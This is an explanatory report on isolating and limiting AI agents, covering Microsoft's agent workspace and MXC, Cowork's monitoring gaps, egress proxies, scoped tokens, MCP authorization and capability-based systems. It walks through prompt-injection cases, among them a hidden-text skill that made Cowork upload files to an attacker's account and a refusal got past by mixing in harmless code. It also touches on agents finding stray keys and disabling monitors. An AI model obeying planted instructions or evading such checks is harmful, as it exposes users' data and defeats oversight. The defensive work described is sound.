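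Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations, but it also shares more with the user. By default, the agent can use any application or folder available to all accounts. It can also get access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the earliest previews, switching on the feature gave agents access to all six. Later builds ask for the user's consent for each agent, but the user still has to allow or refuse all six folders together. Many people keep nearly all their personal files in those folders, so a user who wants help with one spreadsheet may also expose years of bank statements. Cowork is closer to least privilege because the user chooses a single folder to share.

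The support page, last updated in December 2025, still calls the workspace an experimental preview. The workspace is off until an administrator turns it on. In June 2026, Microsoft introduced a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available on October 7. A developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and MXC enforces the list with a suitable kind of boundary.

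Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), describes a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the website's code and read the live server's configuration, but it can't change that configuration, even if it decides that would be the quickest way to finish. The agent doesn't control the policy that sets these limits. The division is sensible, though reading the configuration could give the agent more access than it needs if the file also contains passwords.

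MXC covers several boundaries, at different stages of development:

- **Process isolation** runs an agent's code in the user's own environment with limits on files and the network. It is the default for Windows, and Microsoft classed it as stable in August.
- **Session isolation** gives the agent a separate account, as the workspace does. In August it required a preview build of Windows, and Microsoft had planned to leave interactive desktops for later releases.
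- **Micro-VMs** were still experimental in October, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026).

*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot among the agents that already support MXC. Support for Claude Code was still to come in October, along with tools for companies to manage the containers centrally.

It isn't clear how much protection a deployer should expect. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promised that the agent workspace would rest on recognised security boundaries, which it would defend as it does others in Windows. When MXC was in preview, however, Microsoft warned in its documentation that no MXC profile should yet count as a security boundary, according to an analysis by Origin. MXC's general availability suggests that Microsoft now has more confidence in it, but CodeReport Global cautions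 that general availability is not a security certification.

### What the company can no longer see

Many companies install security software on their employees' computers to detect suspicious programs and file changes. When security teams at these companies evaluated Cowork, they found that this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that confines Claude also blocks the monitoring, because it appears on the host as one large process and the security software can't inspect the programs inside it.

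Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs, but concedes that these are not live monitoring. If an agent starts deleting a mounted folder, security software on the host might notice the file changes, but it couldn't trace them to a program inside the isolated machine. A company that has to monitor every computer it owns may be unable to approve the product.

Microsoft gives agents separate accounts, which show whether the person or the agent acted. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says that administrators can follow an agent's actions with the account and event-log tools they already use. This is possible because the agent runs on the same operating system as everything else, but that also makes an escape easier than from a virtual machine.

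A company could put its security software inside each virtual machine, but it would then have to maintain every copy, and an agent that gained administrator rights might turn the software off. Sending records out of the machine as the agent works would be safer, since the agent couldn't alter records already sent. With a hosted service such as claude.ai, the customer's security software can't monitor the code as it runs, so the customer depends on whatever records the provider supplies.

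### Disposable or persistent

Developers disagree about how much an agent's computer should keep from one task to the next. A disposable environment starts each session in a known state, and any changes an attacker made disappear when the session ends. Microsoft's cloud service Windows 365 for Agents uses this approach. According to *Agent session lifecycle*, it takes a cloud computer from a shared pool for each session, resets it afterwards, and replaces any computer that fails a health check.

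Alpert mentions that disposable computers also let a team reproduce the same environment for everyone and run several sessions in parallel. The main drawbacks are that someone has to describe the environment well enough for a program to rebuild it, and that the agent loses anything it learned or installed when the computer is discarded. A project that takes weeks may depend on notes, partly finished files and software that took an hour to set up.

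Cloudflare therefore keeps the files and treats the computing part as temporary. An isolate can sleep when the agent is idle and resume later from the stored state. This suits long projects, but it also preserves any planted text. Besides an agent's notes and standing instructions, Anthropic lists mounted folders and the saved state of scheduled agents as places where such text can survive.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each session has a 0.1% chance of picking up a planted instruction, and that once saved, the instruction works in every later session. Over 500 sessions, a company that destroyed the environment after each one would expect 0.5 compromised sessions. If it never reset the environment, the chance that the instruction was present by the last session would be

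1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

and the expected number of compromised sessions would be about 107. In practice, the instruction would sometimes fail and someone might find it, so 107 is probably too high. But resetting the environment every ten sessions would lower the figure to about three. A company could get most of the benefit without starting afresh for every task.

The reset has to include everything the agent could have changed. If the company rebuilds the computer but reloads the same notes, the planted text returns with them. In OpenAI's system, developers can store an agent's frequently used instructions and scripts as numbered versions, which the service copies into a new container when needed. The agent keeps its useful methods across resets, and if only developers can publish new versions, an attacker who controls one session can't change what later sessions load.

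Files that leave the environment need as much attention as files that stay. A sandboxed agent that can write to the developer's project folder could leave a Git hook there, and the hook would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer used Git. Anthropic's sandbox package blocks writing to the main places where this can happen. On Linux, it lists these places when the session starts, so it doesn't protect a project that the agent downloads later. Anthropic recommends that, after an unattended run, users review what the agent created.

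Destroying a computer doesn't unsend an email or undo a deletion in a mounted folder. It can also destroy the evidence of an attack, unless the harness has saved a record elsewhere. Disposable computers are therefore best suited to tasks with a small, checkable result, such as a proposed change to a program, while tasks that build on months of notes need some way to check the notes.

### The bug fix in an isolated computer

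The table applies three of these designs to the bug fix described at the beginning. The local sandbox has Claude Code's default limits on shell commands. The virtual machine has the project folder mounted for reading and writing, as in Cowork. The disposable computer has only copies of the project and the bug report.

| Resource | Local sandbox | Virtual machine with the project mounted | Disposable computer with a copy |
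|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Can read it if the user supplies it | Can read it if the user supplies it | Can read its copy |
| Project code | Can change the original | Can change the original | Can change only the copy |
| Other files | Can read most of them | None | None |
| Cloud keys | May be able to read keys stored in files | None, unless the project contains them | None, unless the project contains them |
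| Email | Can't send any while the network is closed | No access to the user's account | No access to the user's account |
| Browser sessions | Can't use them while the network is closed | None | None |

The virtual machine and the disposable computer both remove most of the agent's excess authority while still letting it use a shell and run the tests. The local sandbox removes much less. It depends on the network limit to keep private files private, so a developer who carelessly approves one connection may undo most of the protection. The disposable computer also protects the original code, which stays the same until somebody accepts the agent's changes.

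No design removes the danger of a planted instruction in the bug report or a flaw in the agent's code. Projects also often contain forgotten passwords, sometimes in old versions that Git has kept. To keep the agent from reading those old versions, a deployer might copy only the current one unless the task needs the history. Isolation does not hide the code from the company that runs the model, because the harness sends that company whatever the agent reads.

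Isolation helps less when the task involves the user's own accounts. An agent that has to check a contract against old emails needs those emails, and running the agent in a virtual machine doesn't make them less private. Even the bug fix may require the agent to download a package and publish its change on the site that hosts the code. CodeReport Global notes that a local sandbox can't control what an agent's account may do on a remote service. If the deployer gives the agent a key that can change every project the company has, the agent can change them all from an otherwise empty computer.

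## Network access and credentials

Every address that an isolated computer can contact, and every key it holds, adds to what the agent can do elsewhere.

If the task needs outside access, the deployer has to decide which addresses the agent may contact and what it may do at each one.

### A checkpoint for outgoing traffic

An egress proxy is a checkpoint through which all outgoing network traffic from a sandbox must pass. Xu and colleagues describe the one that OpenAI runs beside each of its hosted containers, which also manages the agent's keys. Suppose an agent needs to read a private project on a code-hosting site:

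1. A program in the container prepares the request. Where the access key belongs, it puts a placeholder, a string that stands for the key but is useless by itself.
2. The request leaves the container and goes to the proxy, since there is no other way out.
3. The proxy looks for the destination on an allowlist, which is a list of approved addresses. If the destination isn't there, the proxy refuses the request.
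4. If the deployer has approved this key for this destination, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. The proxy sends the request on to the site.

The real key never enters the container or the model's context. An attacker who persuades the agent to reveal its keys gets only placeholders. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, where Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials, the credentials file would have contained nothing useful under this design.

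The placeholder keeps the key secret but doesn't limit how the agent uses it. The proxy adds the key to any request for the approved site, including requests prompted by a planted instruction. If the key allows its holder to delete projects, a hijacked agent can delete them without seeing the key. Hardy's compiler had a similar flaw, because its permission to write in a directory applied to any file there that a customer named.

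Encryption also affects what a proxy can check. A simple proxy can compare a request's address with a list without reading the rest of the request. A proxy that inserts a key, or checks which key a request already carries, has to decrypt the request and encrypt it again. Programs in the sandbox will accept this only if the deployer has set them up to trust the proxy.

### Files sent to the wrong account

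Claude Cowork also limited its traffic with an allowlist. The list included the address of Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. The same address also offers the Files API, which stores uploaded files in the account whose key is in the request.

Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed how to steal files this way in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The attack began with a "skill", a document of instructions that users can download and give to Claude. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, the document contained a hidden passage in white, one-point type. When the user asked Cowork to analyse files with the skill, Claude followed the hidden passage and ran a command that uploaded the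 largest available file to the Files API, using a key that the attacker had put in the text. The file arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never asked the user for approval.

The virtual machine confined Claude to the files the user had shared, and the proxy confirmed that the destination was on the list, but neither checked whose account would receive the file. Replacing placeholders with real keys would not have prevented the theft, because the attacker supplied a working key.

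Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Johann Rehberger had already used this route in 2025 to take data from the environment where Claude runs code. Claude refused at first, but the attack worked once Rehberger mixed harmless code into the instructions. OODA Loop's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic initially dismissed the finding and later accepted it as a vulnerability.

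Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine for that session, so it rejects requests that use a key an attacker has planted in a file. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf, which might have provided another way out of the virtual machine.

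Anthropic couldn't make this check on its own servers, because an upload from Cowork with the attacker's key looks the same there as an ordinary upload by the attacker. The request can be linked to the victim's session only inside the virtual machine, so the proxy runs there. But an agent with administrator rights inside the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address gives the agent every function it can reach there. Approving the API so that Cowork could consult Claude also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Such an entry is much less precise than the capabilities Hardy recommended, because it names an address without limiting what the agent may do there.

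A deployer can check whether a stranger could have an account at each approved address. Code-hosting sites, package libraries and cloud storage services often serve a company and its attackers from the same address. A narrower rule could let the agent download packages but not publish them, or upload files only to the company's account. The proxy would then have to inspect each request and determine what it does at that service, which takes more work than keeping a list of names. The extra work is worthwhile for services that accept uploads, because a theft is hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic points out that the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

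### From borrowed logins to temporary tokens

The key in a request determines what the agent can do once the request arrives. Deployers give agents access in several ways:

| Kind of access | What it allows | When it ends | Who appears to have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own login | Everything the user can do | When the user's session ends | The user |
| A long-lived key | Often everything the service offers | When somebody revokes it | Whoever owns the key |
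| A short-lived, scoped token | Named operations, sometimes on named resources | Usually within hours | The user or the agent, depending on the service |
| An account or identity for the agent | Whatever the owner has granted it | When the owner closes it | The agent |

These can overlap. An agent with its own identity still needs some kind of credential, and the safest choice is usually a short-lived token.

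Giving an agent a person's login or a long-lived key remains common because both are quick to set up. *Back to the Future*, written by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2026, warns against both. An agent that uses a person's login can impersonate that person, which makes it hard to prove later who approved a payment or opened a health record. A long-lived key doesn't show who is using it, because it works for anyone who has a copy. People often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, where an agent looking for another way to finish its task may find them.

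A short token lifetime mainly limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. A one-hour token copied at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day token. Narrowing a token's scope helps more than shortening its lifetime when an agent is hijacked, because the agent already has the token and can delete a project in seconds.

Cowork gives its virtual machine a reduced-access token that lasts for one session. Anthropic can revoke this token without logging the user out, but revocation may take a little time to work. Parkinson and colleagues note that services may cache a token and that requests already in progress will finish.

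### What one GitHub token can do

Parkinson and colleagues use GitHub to show how much the choice of token matters. Suppose a user connects a coding agent to GitHub with a "classic" personal access token and gives the token the broad `repo` scope. The token then covers every repository (project) open to the user, and the agent has roughly 40 tools to use there, including 16 that can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

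In the worked example, the user has access to 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If every tool worked in every repository, the token would allow about 2,000 combinations of a tool and a repository, of which the task would need two.

In one reported attack, text planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. Parkinson and colleagues say that a fine-grained token restricted to reading that one repository would have prevented this. The agent might still have followed the instruction, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private code.

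The narrow token is no longer enough when the user asks for something else. If the next task is to repair a failing build, the agent must be able to change code, and the task after that may involve another repository. A user who has to create a new token each time will be tempted to create one that covers everything.

Software can issue credentials for each task automatically. A company can register a GitHub App, a program with its own access to GitHub, and have it issue tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. The harness could request a read token when the agent has to write a summary and a write token when it has to make a repair. The program that issues the tokens needs every permission it can grant, so it has to run where the agent can't control it.

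Hiding tools from the model is a poor substitute for a narrower token. A deployer could keep the classic token and show the agent only the two tools for reading issues, which would suffice if the agent had no other way to act. But an agent with a shell might find the token in a file or a setting and send its own requests to GitHub, which would accept them. The program that runs the tools also holds the full token, so a flaw in that program could expose all 50 repositories.

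### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Narrow tokens would be easier to use if every service offered them in the same way. The closest thing to a common standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month. The protocol's current access rules, set out in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), took effect with the July 28 release. They build on OAuth, an older standard that lets a user give an application a limited token instead of a password.

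When an agent's software contacts a protected tool server without a token, the server refuses the request and should list the required scopes, such as `files:read`. The software then opens a browser page where the user can approve access. If the user approves, the software receives a token to include in later requests.

Each token is valid for one server, which the agent's software must name when it asks for the token. The server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass them on. If the other servers follow the same rule, a malicious tool server can't use the token it receives to open the user's files on another server.

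If the agent later tries to change a file, the server refuses and names the missing scope, `files:write`. The agent's software should then request a new token that combines this scope with all the scopes it requested before, so that the user doesn't have to approve the old ones again when the agent returns to earlier work. However, no step removes scopes the agent has finished using, so by the end of a long session the token may cover everything that any step required. Parkinson and colleagues' leases avoid this by making each extra permission expire separately.

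The rules also leave out much of what happens on a user's own computer. Authorization is optional in MCP, and tool servers that run locally and communicate directly with the agent's software are supposed to take their credentials from the environment instead, usually from settings or files on the machine. An agent on a developer's laptop may therefore use MCP for every tool and still depend on whatever keys the developer has there.

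*The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists six changes to authorization in the July release. One requires the agent's software to check which authorization server sent a response, so that an attacker can't trick it into sending a login code to the wrong server. Another ties stored credentials to the server that issued them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, says none of them introduces a fundamentally new concept. The changes make it harder for an attacker to redirect credentials, but they don't narrow the scopes.

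In the Model Context Protocol roadmap of November 16, 2026, the maintainers acknowledge that the authorization process is still designed for a person with a browser. More and more requests come from agents that run in the cloud while the user is absent, or that start helper agents which should have less authority than the agents that started them. Many existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. The maintainers plan a standard way for an agent to use its own identity or one that a user has delegated to it.

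The maintainers also want to finish and promote a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession. It ties a token to a private key, and the software must use that key to sign each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The method wouldn't stop a hijacked agent whose own software signs the requests. The next release, first planned for December 2026, is now due on March 30, 2027.

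### An identity for the agent

Anthropic regards it as an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suspects the answer will be a blend of the two. Each option causes problems if a company uses it alone.

An agent that acts purely as the user has the same drawbacks as one with a borrowed login. An agent that acts purely as itself can become a confused deputy. Suppose a company gives a personnel assistant access to the payroll, and a junior employee asks it for a manager's salary. If the payroll system checks only the assistant's permissions, it will supply the figure. The system should check both parties and allow only

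U ∩ A

where U is what the user may do and A is what the agent may do. The manager's salary is outside U, so the request fails. A token for the particular task could narrow this further.

Even then, an agent's identity doesn't show whether the user wanted the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a valid credential can show which agent sent a request without showing that a person delegated that request to it. If a planted instruction makes the assistant email a salary that the user is entitled to see, everything the assistant does may still be within both U and A.

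Separate identities for agents have wide support. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a NIST request for information about agent security. Okta, Cloudflare, the OpenID Foundation and others favoured giving agents distinct identities, with limited permissions that companies could revoke at machine speed. They broadly agreed that NIST's existing identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

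NIST is still at an early stage. In February it published a discussion document, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asks basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has released a summary of them and plans a project to demonstrate working methods with companies. In November, the project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments to help draft a description of the project. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI.)

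Companies can already use OAuth and similar standards to issue short-lived tokens that work for one service. NIST expects more difficulty with consumer websites. A shop or bank doesn't control the agent a customer uses, and if the customer has given the agent their password, the site may be unable to tell the two apart. Work has only begun on credentials that would identify a consumer's agent and link it to its owner.

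### When a service offers only a broad key

An agent's software can request only the permissions that a service defines. NIST warns that API keys give "broad, unscoped access" and provide no way to set finer limits. In the calendar example, the provider offered no permission that covered only reading the calendar, so every choice gave the agent access it didn't need. Writing "read only" in the agent's instructions doesn't change what the service will accept.

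MCP's rules depend on the service in the same way. If a tool server doesn't name the scopes that a request needs, the agent's software asks for every scope on the server's published list. The list is meant to contain only what basic use requires, but the server's developer decides what to put on it. If there is no list, the software requests a token without naming any scopes, and the authorization server decides what the token will cover.

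A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets software describe the access it wants in detail instead of choosing from a fixed set of scopes. An agent could, for example, request permission to pay one invoice up to a stated amount. This also works only if the service supports the standard and enforces the details of the permission it grants.

If a service doesn't offer a narrowly scoped key, a deployer can put a program between the agent and the service. The program keeps the broad key outside the sandbox and offers the agent only a few functions, such as reading one calendar. This limits the agent's authority as long as the program works correctly, but a flaw could expose everything the key covers. Anthropic's experience with Cowork illustrates the risk, because the part that failed was the proxy Anthropic had written itself.

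Another solution is to give the agent its own account and share only the items it needs. This works well for a document service that lets people share individual files, but badly for one where every team member can see everything.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need the key. In the bug-fix example, the agent could leave its finished change on the disposable computer, and the developer could review it and publish it from their own account. The developer would have to publish the change by hand, but the agent would need no permission to publish.

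## Capability-based operating systems and revocable grants

An isolated computer limits what an agent can reach outside it but does little to separate the programs inside it. Every program the agent starts, including a package it just downloaded, normally runs with all the access of the agent's account. A capability-based operating system removes this ambient authority. Each program starts with no access and can use only the resources for which it has received a capability.

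### How capabilities work

The kernel keeps a list of capabilities for each running program. Each entry identifies one resource, such as a file, a folder or a network connection, and what the program may do with it. The program refers to an entry by its position, for example by asking to read from item 3. Programs can't edit the list, so they can't forge a capability. A program with no entry for a password file can't open it, even if it knows the file's name.

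A program can receive capabilities from the program that started it, or later from any program it can already communicate with. It can pass on only what it holds, but it can weaken a capability first, which specialists call attenuation. If a capability covers a set of resources S with a set of rights r, its holder can pass on a version that covers S′ with rights r′ only if

S′ ⊆ S and r′ ⊆ r

A program can weaken a capability before passing it on, but cannot strengthen it. For example, a program that can read and write a folder can give another program read access to a single file in it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) credits Mark Miller with developing capabilities into a unified theory, and treats this rule as the theory's central insight. The rule applies to each capability separately, so a program that receives one capability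 from each of two others may be able to do something that neither of them could do alone.

The giver can also take access back. One method is to hand over a capability for a small intermediary program, which forwards requests to the file until the giver switches it off. Another is for the kernel to record which capabilities were derived from which. The seL4 kernel does this, so a program can revoke every capability derived from one it holds, even those that have passed through many other programs.

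Capabilities also prevent the problem with Hardy's compiler. The Tymshare customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would not have had one for the billing file.

### From 1966 to the systems in use

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term "capability" in a 1966 paper about computers that ran several people's programs at once. In the 1970s Tymshare began to build a capability system, later named KeyKOS, with Norman Hardy as its chief architect. It ran on IBM mainframes and regularly saved the state of the whole machine, including the capabilities, so that programs could resume after a power failure. In the 1990s Jonathan Shapiro led the development of EROS, a successor for ordinary PCs, and found that it could match the speed of conventional systems.

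None of these systems displaced Unix. HackerNoon's *The kernel is where sovereignty lives* gives two practical reasons: adding capabilities to an existing system meant restructuring how the whole system grants access, and the confused deputies of the time were compilers and servers that could do only limited harm. The second reason applies less to an agent that works for hours and reads text from strangers.

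Four current systems apply the idea in different ways:

| System | What it is | What it enforces | How existing programs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | A very small kernel, used mainly in specialised secure devices | Programs need capabilities to use memory or communicate with one another | Usually in a virtual machine |
| Capsicum | Part of the FreeBSD operating system | A program that enters capability mode keeps only what it has opened or receives later | As before, until a developer adapts them |
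| Fuchsia | Google's operating system for some of its smart displays | A program can use only the handles it has received, each with its own rights | Through a compatibility layer for Linux programs |
| WASI | A system interface for programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable code format | A program can open files only in folders that the host passes to it | After a developer recompiles them |

seL4 has the strongest evidence behind it. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that its code matches its specification, as Reusch, Hille and colleagues (2026) recount in a lecture on the kernel. seL4's whitepaper describes further proofs that the kernel protects confidentiality, integrity and availability "in a correctly configured" system. These proofs show that the kernel will enforce the owner's grants, but they can't show that the owner chose the right ones.

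They also leave some gaps. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI-seL4 and CHERI-Microkit released* notes that seL4 doesn't separate components that share the same region of memory. Programs may also leak information through the timing of their actions. According to the *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, researchers at UNSW Sydney are still working on a proof that seL4 can prevent this.

*Capsicum* describes the FreeBSD system of the same name as a hybrid that preserves existing Unix interfaces and gives developers a path towards capabilities. Unix already gives a program a numbered file descriptor for each file it opens, and Capsicum turns these descriptors into capabilities. The program opens what it needs, limits the rights on each descriptor and then enters capability mode, which it can't leave. From then on, it can't open arbitrary files on the disk by name.

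Vivian Voss illustrates the difference with tcpdump, a program that records network traffic. On FreeBSD, an attacker who takes over tcpdump can read packets from one device and write to one file. Linux instead filters tcpdump's requests by type, not by target, so if the filter allows reading, the attacker can read from anything tcpdump has open.

### Granting access by choosing a file

Somebody has to give a program its first capabilities. A written list would be tedious, and a prompt for every file would lead to approval fatigue. The powerbox pattern makes the grant part of something the user does anyway. A text editor with no access to the user's files opens one as follows:

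1. The editor asks the powerbox, a trusted part of the system, to show a file dialog.
2. The powerbox shows the user's files. The editor can't see the list.
3. The user picks a file.
4. The powerbox gives the editor a capability for that file only.

Apple's sandbox for Mac applications can give an application access to a file when the user chooses it. The upload button on a web page works the same way, where the website receives the chosen file but can't browse the disk. The user doesn't have to judge whether a technical request is reasonable, because choosing the file grants permission.

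A user could start the bug fix the same way, by dragging the bug report and the project folder into the agent's window. Cowork's folder picker already works much like this. The powerbox is less convenient when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs something else, because each new request interrupts the user. Even so, "choose the signed contract with this supplier" is an easier request to answer than "allow access to this path". The powerbox doesn't help a user who doesn't know where the contract is and wanted the agent to find it.

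An agent that can click anywhere on the user's desktop could click in the powerbox's dialog and grant itself access to a file. To prevent this, the powerbox would have to appear on a display that the agent can't control, or accept input only from the person's own keyboard and mouse.

### The bug fix with capabilities

The table shows one way to divide access for the bug fix. The harness gives the agent its capabilities, and the agent passes weaker ones to the test runner, the program that runs the project's tests.

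| Resource | Agent | Test runner |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Read | None |
| Source code and tests | Read and write | Read |
| Build and release scripts | Read | Read |
| Compilers and other installed programs | Run | Run |
| Temporary folder | Read and write | Read and write one subfolder |
| Package library | Download | None |
| Code-hosting site | Submit one proposed change through a go-between | None |

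The agent still has a general shell, so it can combine programs, write new ones and install packages in the temporary folder. But a command to delete the user's home folder fails, because the agent has no capability for that folder. A script the agent writes receives at most the agent's own capabilities, so nobody has to predict its effects from its text, which is what the policy checkers for shell commands tried to do.

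The test runner's weaker set of capabilities matters because tests run other people's code. A malicious downloaded package can read the source code during a test but can't change it or send it to an outside server. In an ordinary sandbox, it could do anything the agent could. Even with the weaker set, the package can print a planted instruction in the test results, which the agent will read. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the package has no permission to edit the code but may gain the authority to do so by influencing the agent.

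The harness keeps the original capabilities and gives the agent revocable versions, so it can reduce the agent's access as the work proceeds. It revokes the download capability once the packages are in place. When the tests finish, the agent revokes the capabilities it gave the test runner. When the agent submits its change, the harness revokes everything that remains, and the kernel also revokes any capabilities derived from those, so a program still running in the background loses its access too.

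A disposable computer with a copy of the project would remove much of the same excess authority. Capabilities also divide access among the programs inside that computer and let the harness withdraw that access before the task ends. They don't remove all of R \ N, the access beyond what the task needs, because the agent can still change source files unrelated to the bug unless someone knows in advance which ones those are.

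### Withdrawing access when a subtask ends

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tests revocation with coding agents. The title refers to temporary access that an agent keeps after the reason for it has gone. PORTICO, the system in the study, stands between an agent and its tools and applies a written contract for each task. One contract covers a change that adds a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file, that file's test, and the command that runs the test. The work then proceeds in stages:

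1. The agent asks for a second source file, which the contract makes available on request.
2. PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and writing that file.
3. The agent edits the file and runs the tests.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles, and any later attempt to use them fails.

PORTICO responds only to trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself, so an agent can't keep its access by claiming that the work is unfinished. PORTICO's grants end when the subtask does, unlike Parkinson and colleagues' leases, which expire after a set time.

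The main experiment used a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. One set of tasks placed tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach. Another required legitimate access beyond what the agent started with.

| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden effect, first set | Tasks completed, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% |
| General sandbox | 86% | 97% |
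| PORTICO, starting access only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO, with temporary grants | 0% | 87% |

The rise from 21% to 87% shows how much an agent can gain from being able to request more access. The zeros are less informative because the same contract defined both what PORTICO blocked and what the researcher counted as forbidden.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both versions completed all ten runs of a test. When the agent later tried to read a temporary file again, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six other cases, the model received a planted instruction to reuse old access to change a file, alter the project's Git data or contact an outside server. The harmful action took effect in all six cases without revocation and in none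 with it.

These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often leftover access causes harm in ordinary use. Fourteen tasks in real Python projects produced no forbidden effects under any arrangement, including full access. Revocation can also prevent agents from completing their tasks. In a supplementary test of 42 task-model combinations, agents succeeded in 31 with PORTICO and in all 42 when they kept their grants. Some contracts withdrew access too early or offered no way to regain it, and some agents never asked for a new grant.

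PORTICO blocks expired options and also hides them from the agent. Santos-Grueiro tested whether hiding them reduces forbidden attempts. In 20 runs, PORTICO blocked 67 attempts, compared with 84 when the agent could see every option. A smaller test had the opposite result, with 48 blocked attempts when expired options were hidden and 39 when they were visible, so the benefit of hiding them is uncertain.

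PORTICO translates each shell command into a list of known effects and blocks any command it can't classify unless someone approves it, so the study doesn't test an unrestricted shell. A kernel that enforced capabilities could withdraw access from any program without interpreting commands.

### Limits that travel with the data

Limits on each tool don't prevent a harmful combination, such as reading a salary spreadsheet and then emailing the salaries. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call it permission laundering and address it by attaching limits to the data. Each piece of data x has a set B(x) of places it may still go. When a tool combines several pieces into a new one, y, the new set is

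B(y) = P ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where P is the widest set that the tool's output may ever have. An intersection never adds a member, so no chain of tools can send data to a place that was forbidden to any of its sources.

In the bug-fix example, suppose the agent may send the customer's report to the screen, the code-hosting site and the customer, but may send the private source code only to the screen and the code-hosting site. A fix based on both may go only where both may go, so the agent can submit it to the code-hosting site but can't email it to the customer.

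The agent can't send the customer a harmless note that the bug is fixed, either. ChainCaps can't trace which parts of a model's context influenced a sentence, so everything the model writes inherits the limits of everything it has read. The user can approve a single exception. Resetting these limits between tasks reduced wrongful refusals in difficult harmless cases from 45% to 20%.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, three times each. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in 0% to 4.8% with it. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks.

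The results depend heavily on manifests, the files that describe what each tool can do and where its data may go. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked 100% of attacks when experts wrote the manifests, 90.9% when the manifests followed a checklist, and 27.3% when they were naive. With the naive manifests, agents also completed just half of the harmless tasks. Anyone who wants to use ChainCaps with thousands of existing tools will need good manifests for all of them.

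Most of the attacks that still worked in the main test used shell pipes, scripts that the agent wrote and ran later, or indirect injection. ChainCaps monitors only the calls that pass through it, so it can lose track of data inside a shell. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding checks at the operating-system level. Capabilities could solve part of the problem. If the harness starts the shell without any network capability, a script can still mix and disguise data but can't send it anywhere itself.

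*AgentCap* (2026) uses capabilities to control groups of agents. Each capability is valid for one agent and one session, and limits the action, resource, purpose, lifetime and amount of use. An agent can give a helper some of its access but never more than it has. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on the AgentDojo or InjecAgent benchmarks. Both benchmarks use typed tools, so neither tests how well the method works with a shell.

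### Agents on capability-based systems

There appears to be no published test of a language-model agent running on seL4, Fuchsia or another capability-based operating system. The 2026 seL4 Summit included a talk on agents that help engineers write and check software for seL4, but none of the summit's abstracts describes an agent running on the kernel.

capOS's *Proposal* comes closest. It is a design for agents on a capability-based operating system, with no results from running one. The model runs as a separate program that holds no capabilities for the user's files or tools. It can only propose a tool call. A trusted program called the runner holds the user's capabilities and decides whether to make the call, ask the user or refuse. Reading a file may happen automatically, for instance, while starting a program needs the user's consent.

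capOS never runs the model's text as a command. If a web page leads the model to write `rm -rf /`, the Unix command to delete everything on the disk, capOS only displays the text. This protection comes from having the model act through typed tools, so the design doesn't show whether an agent could keep a general shell on such a system.

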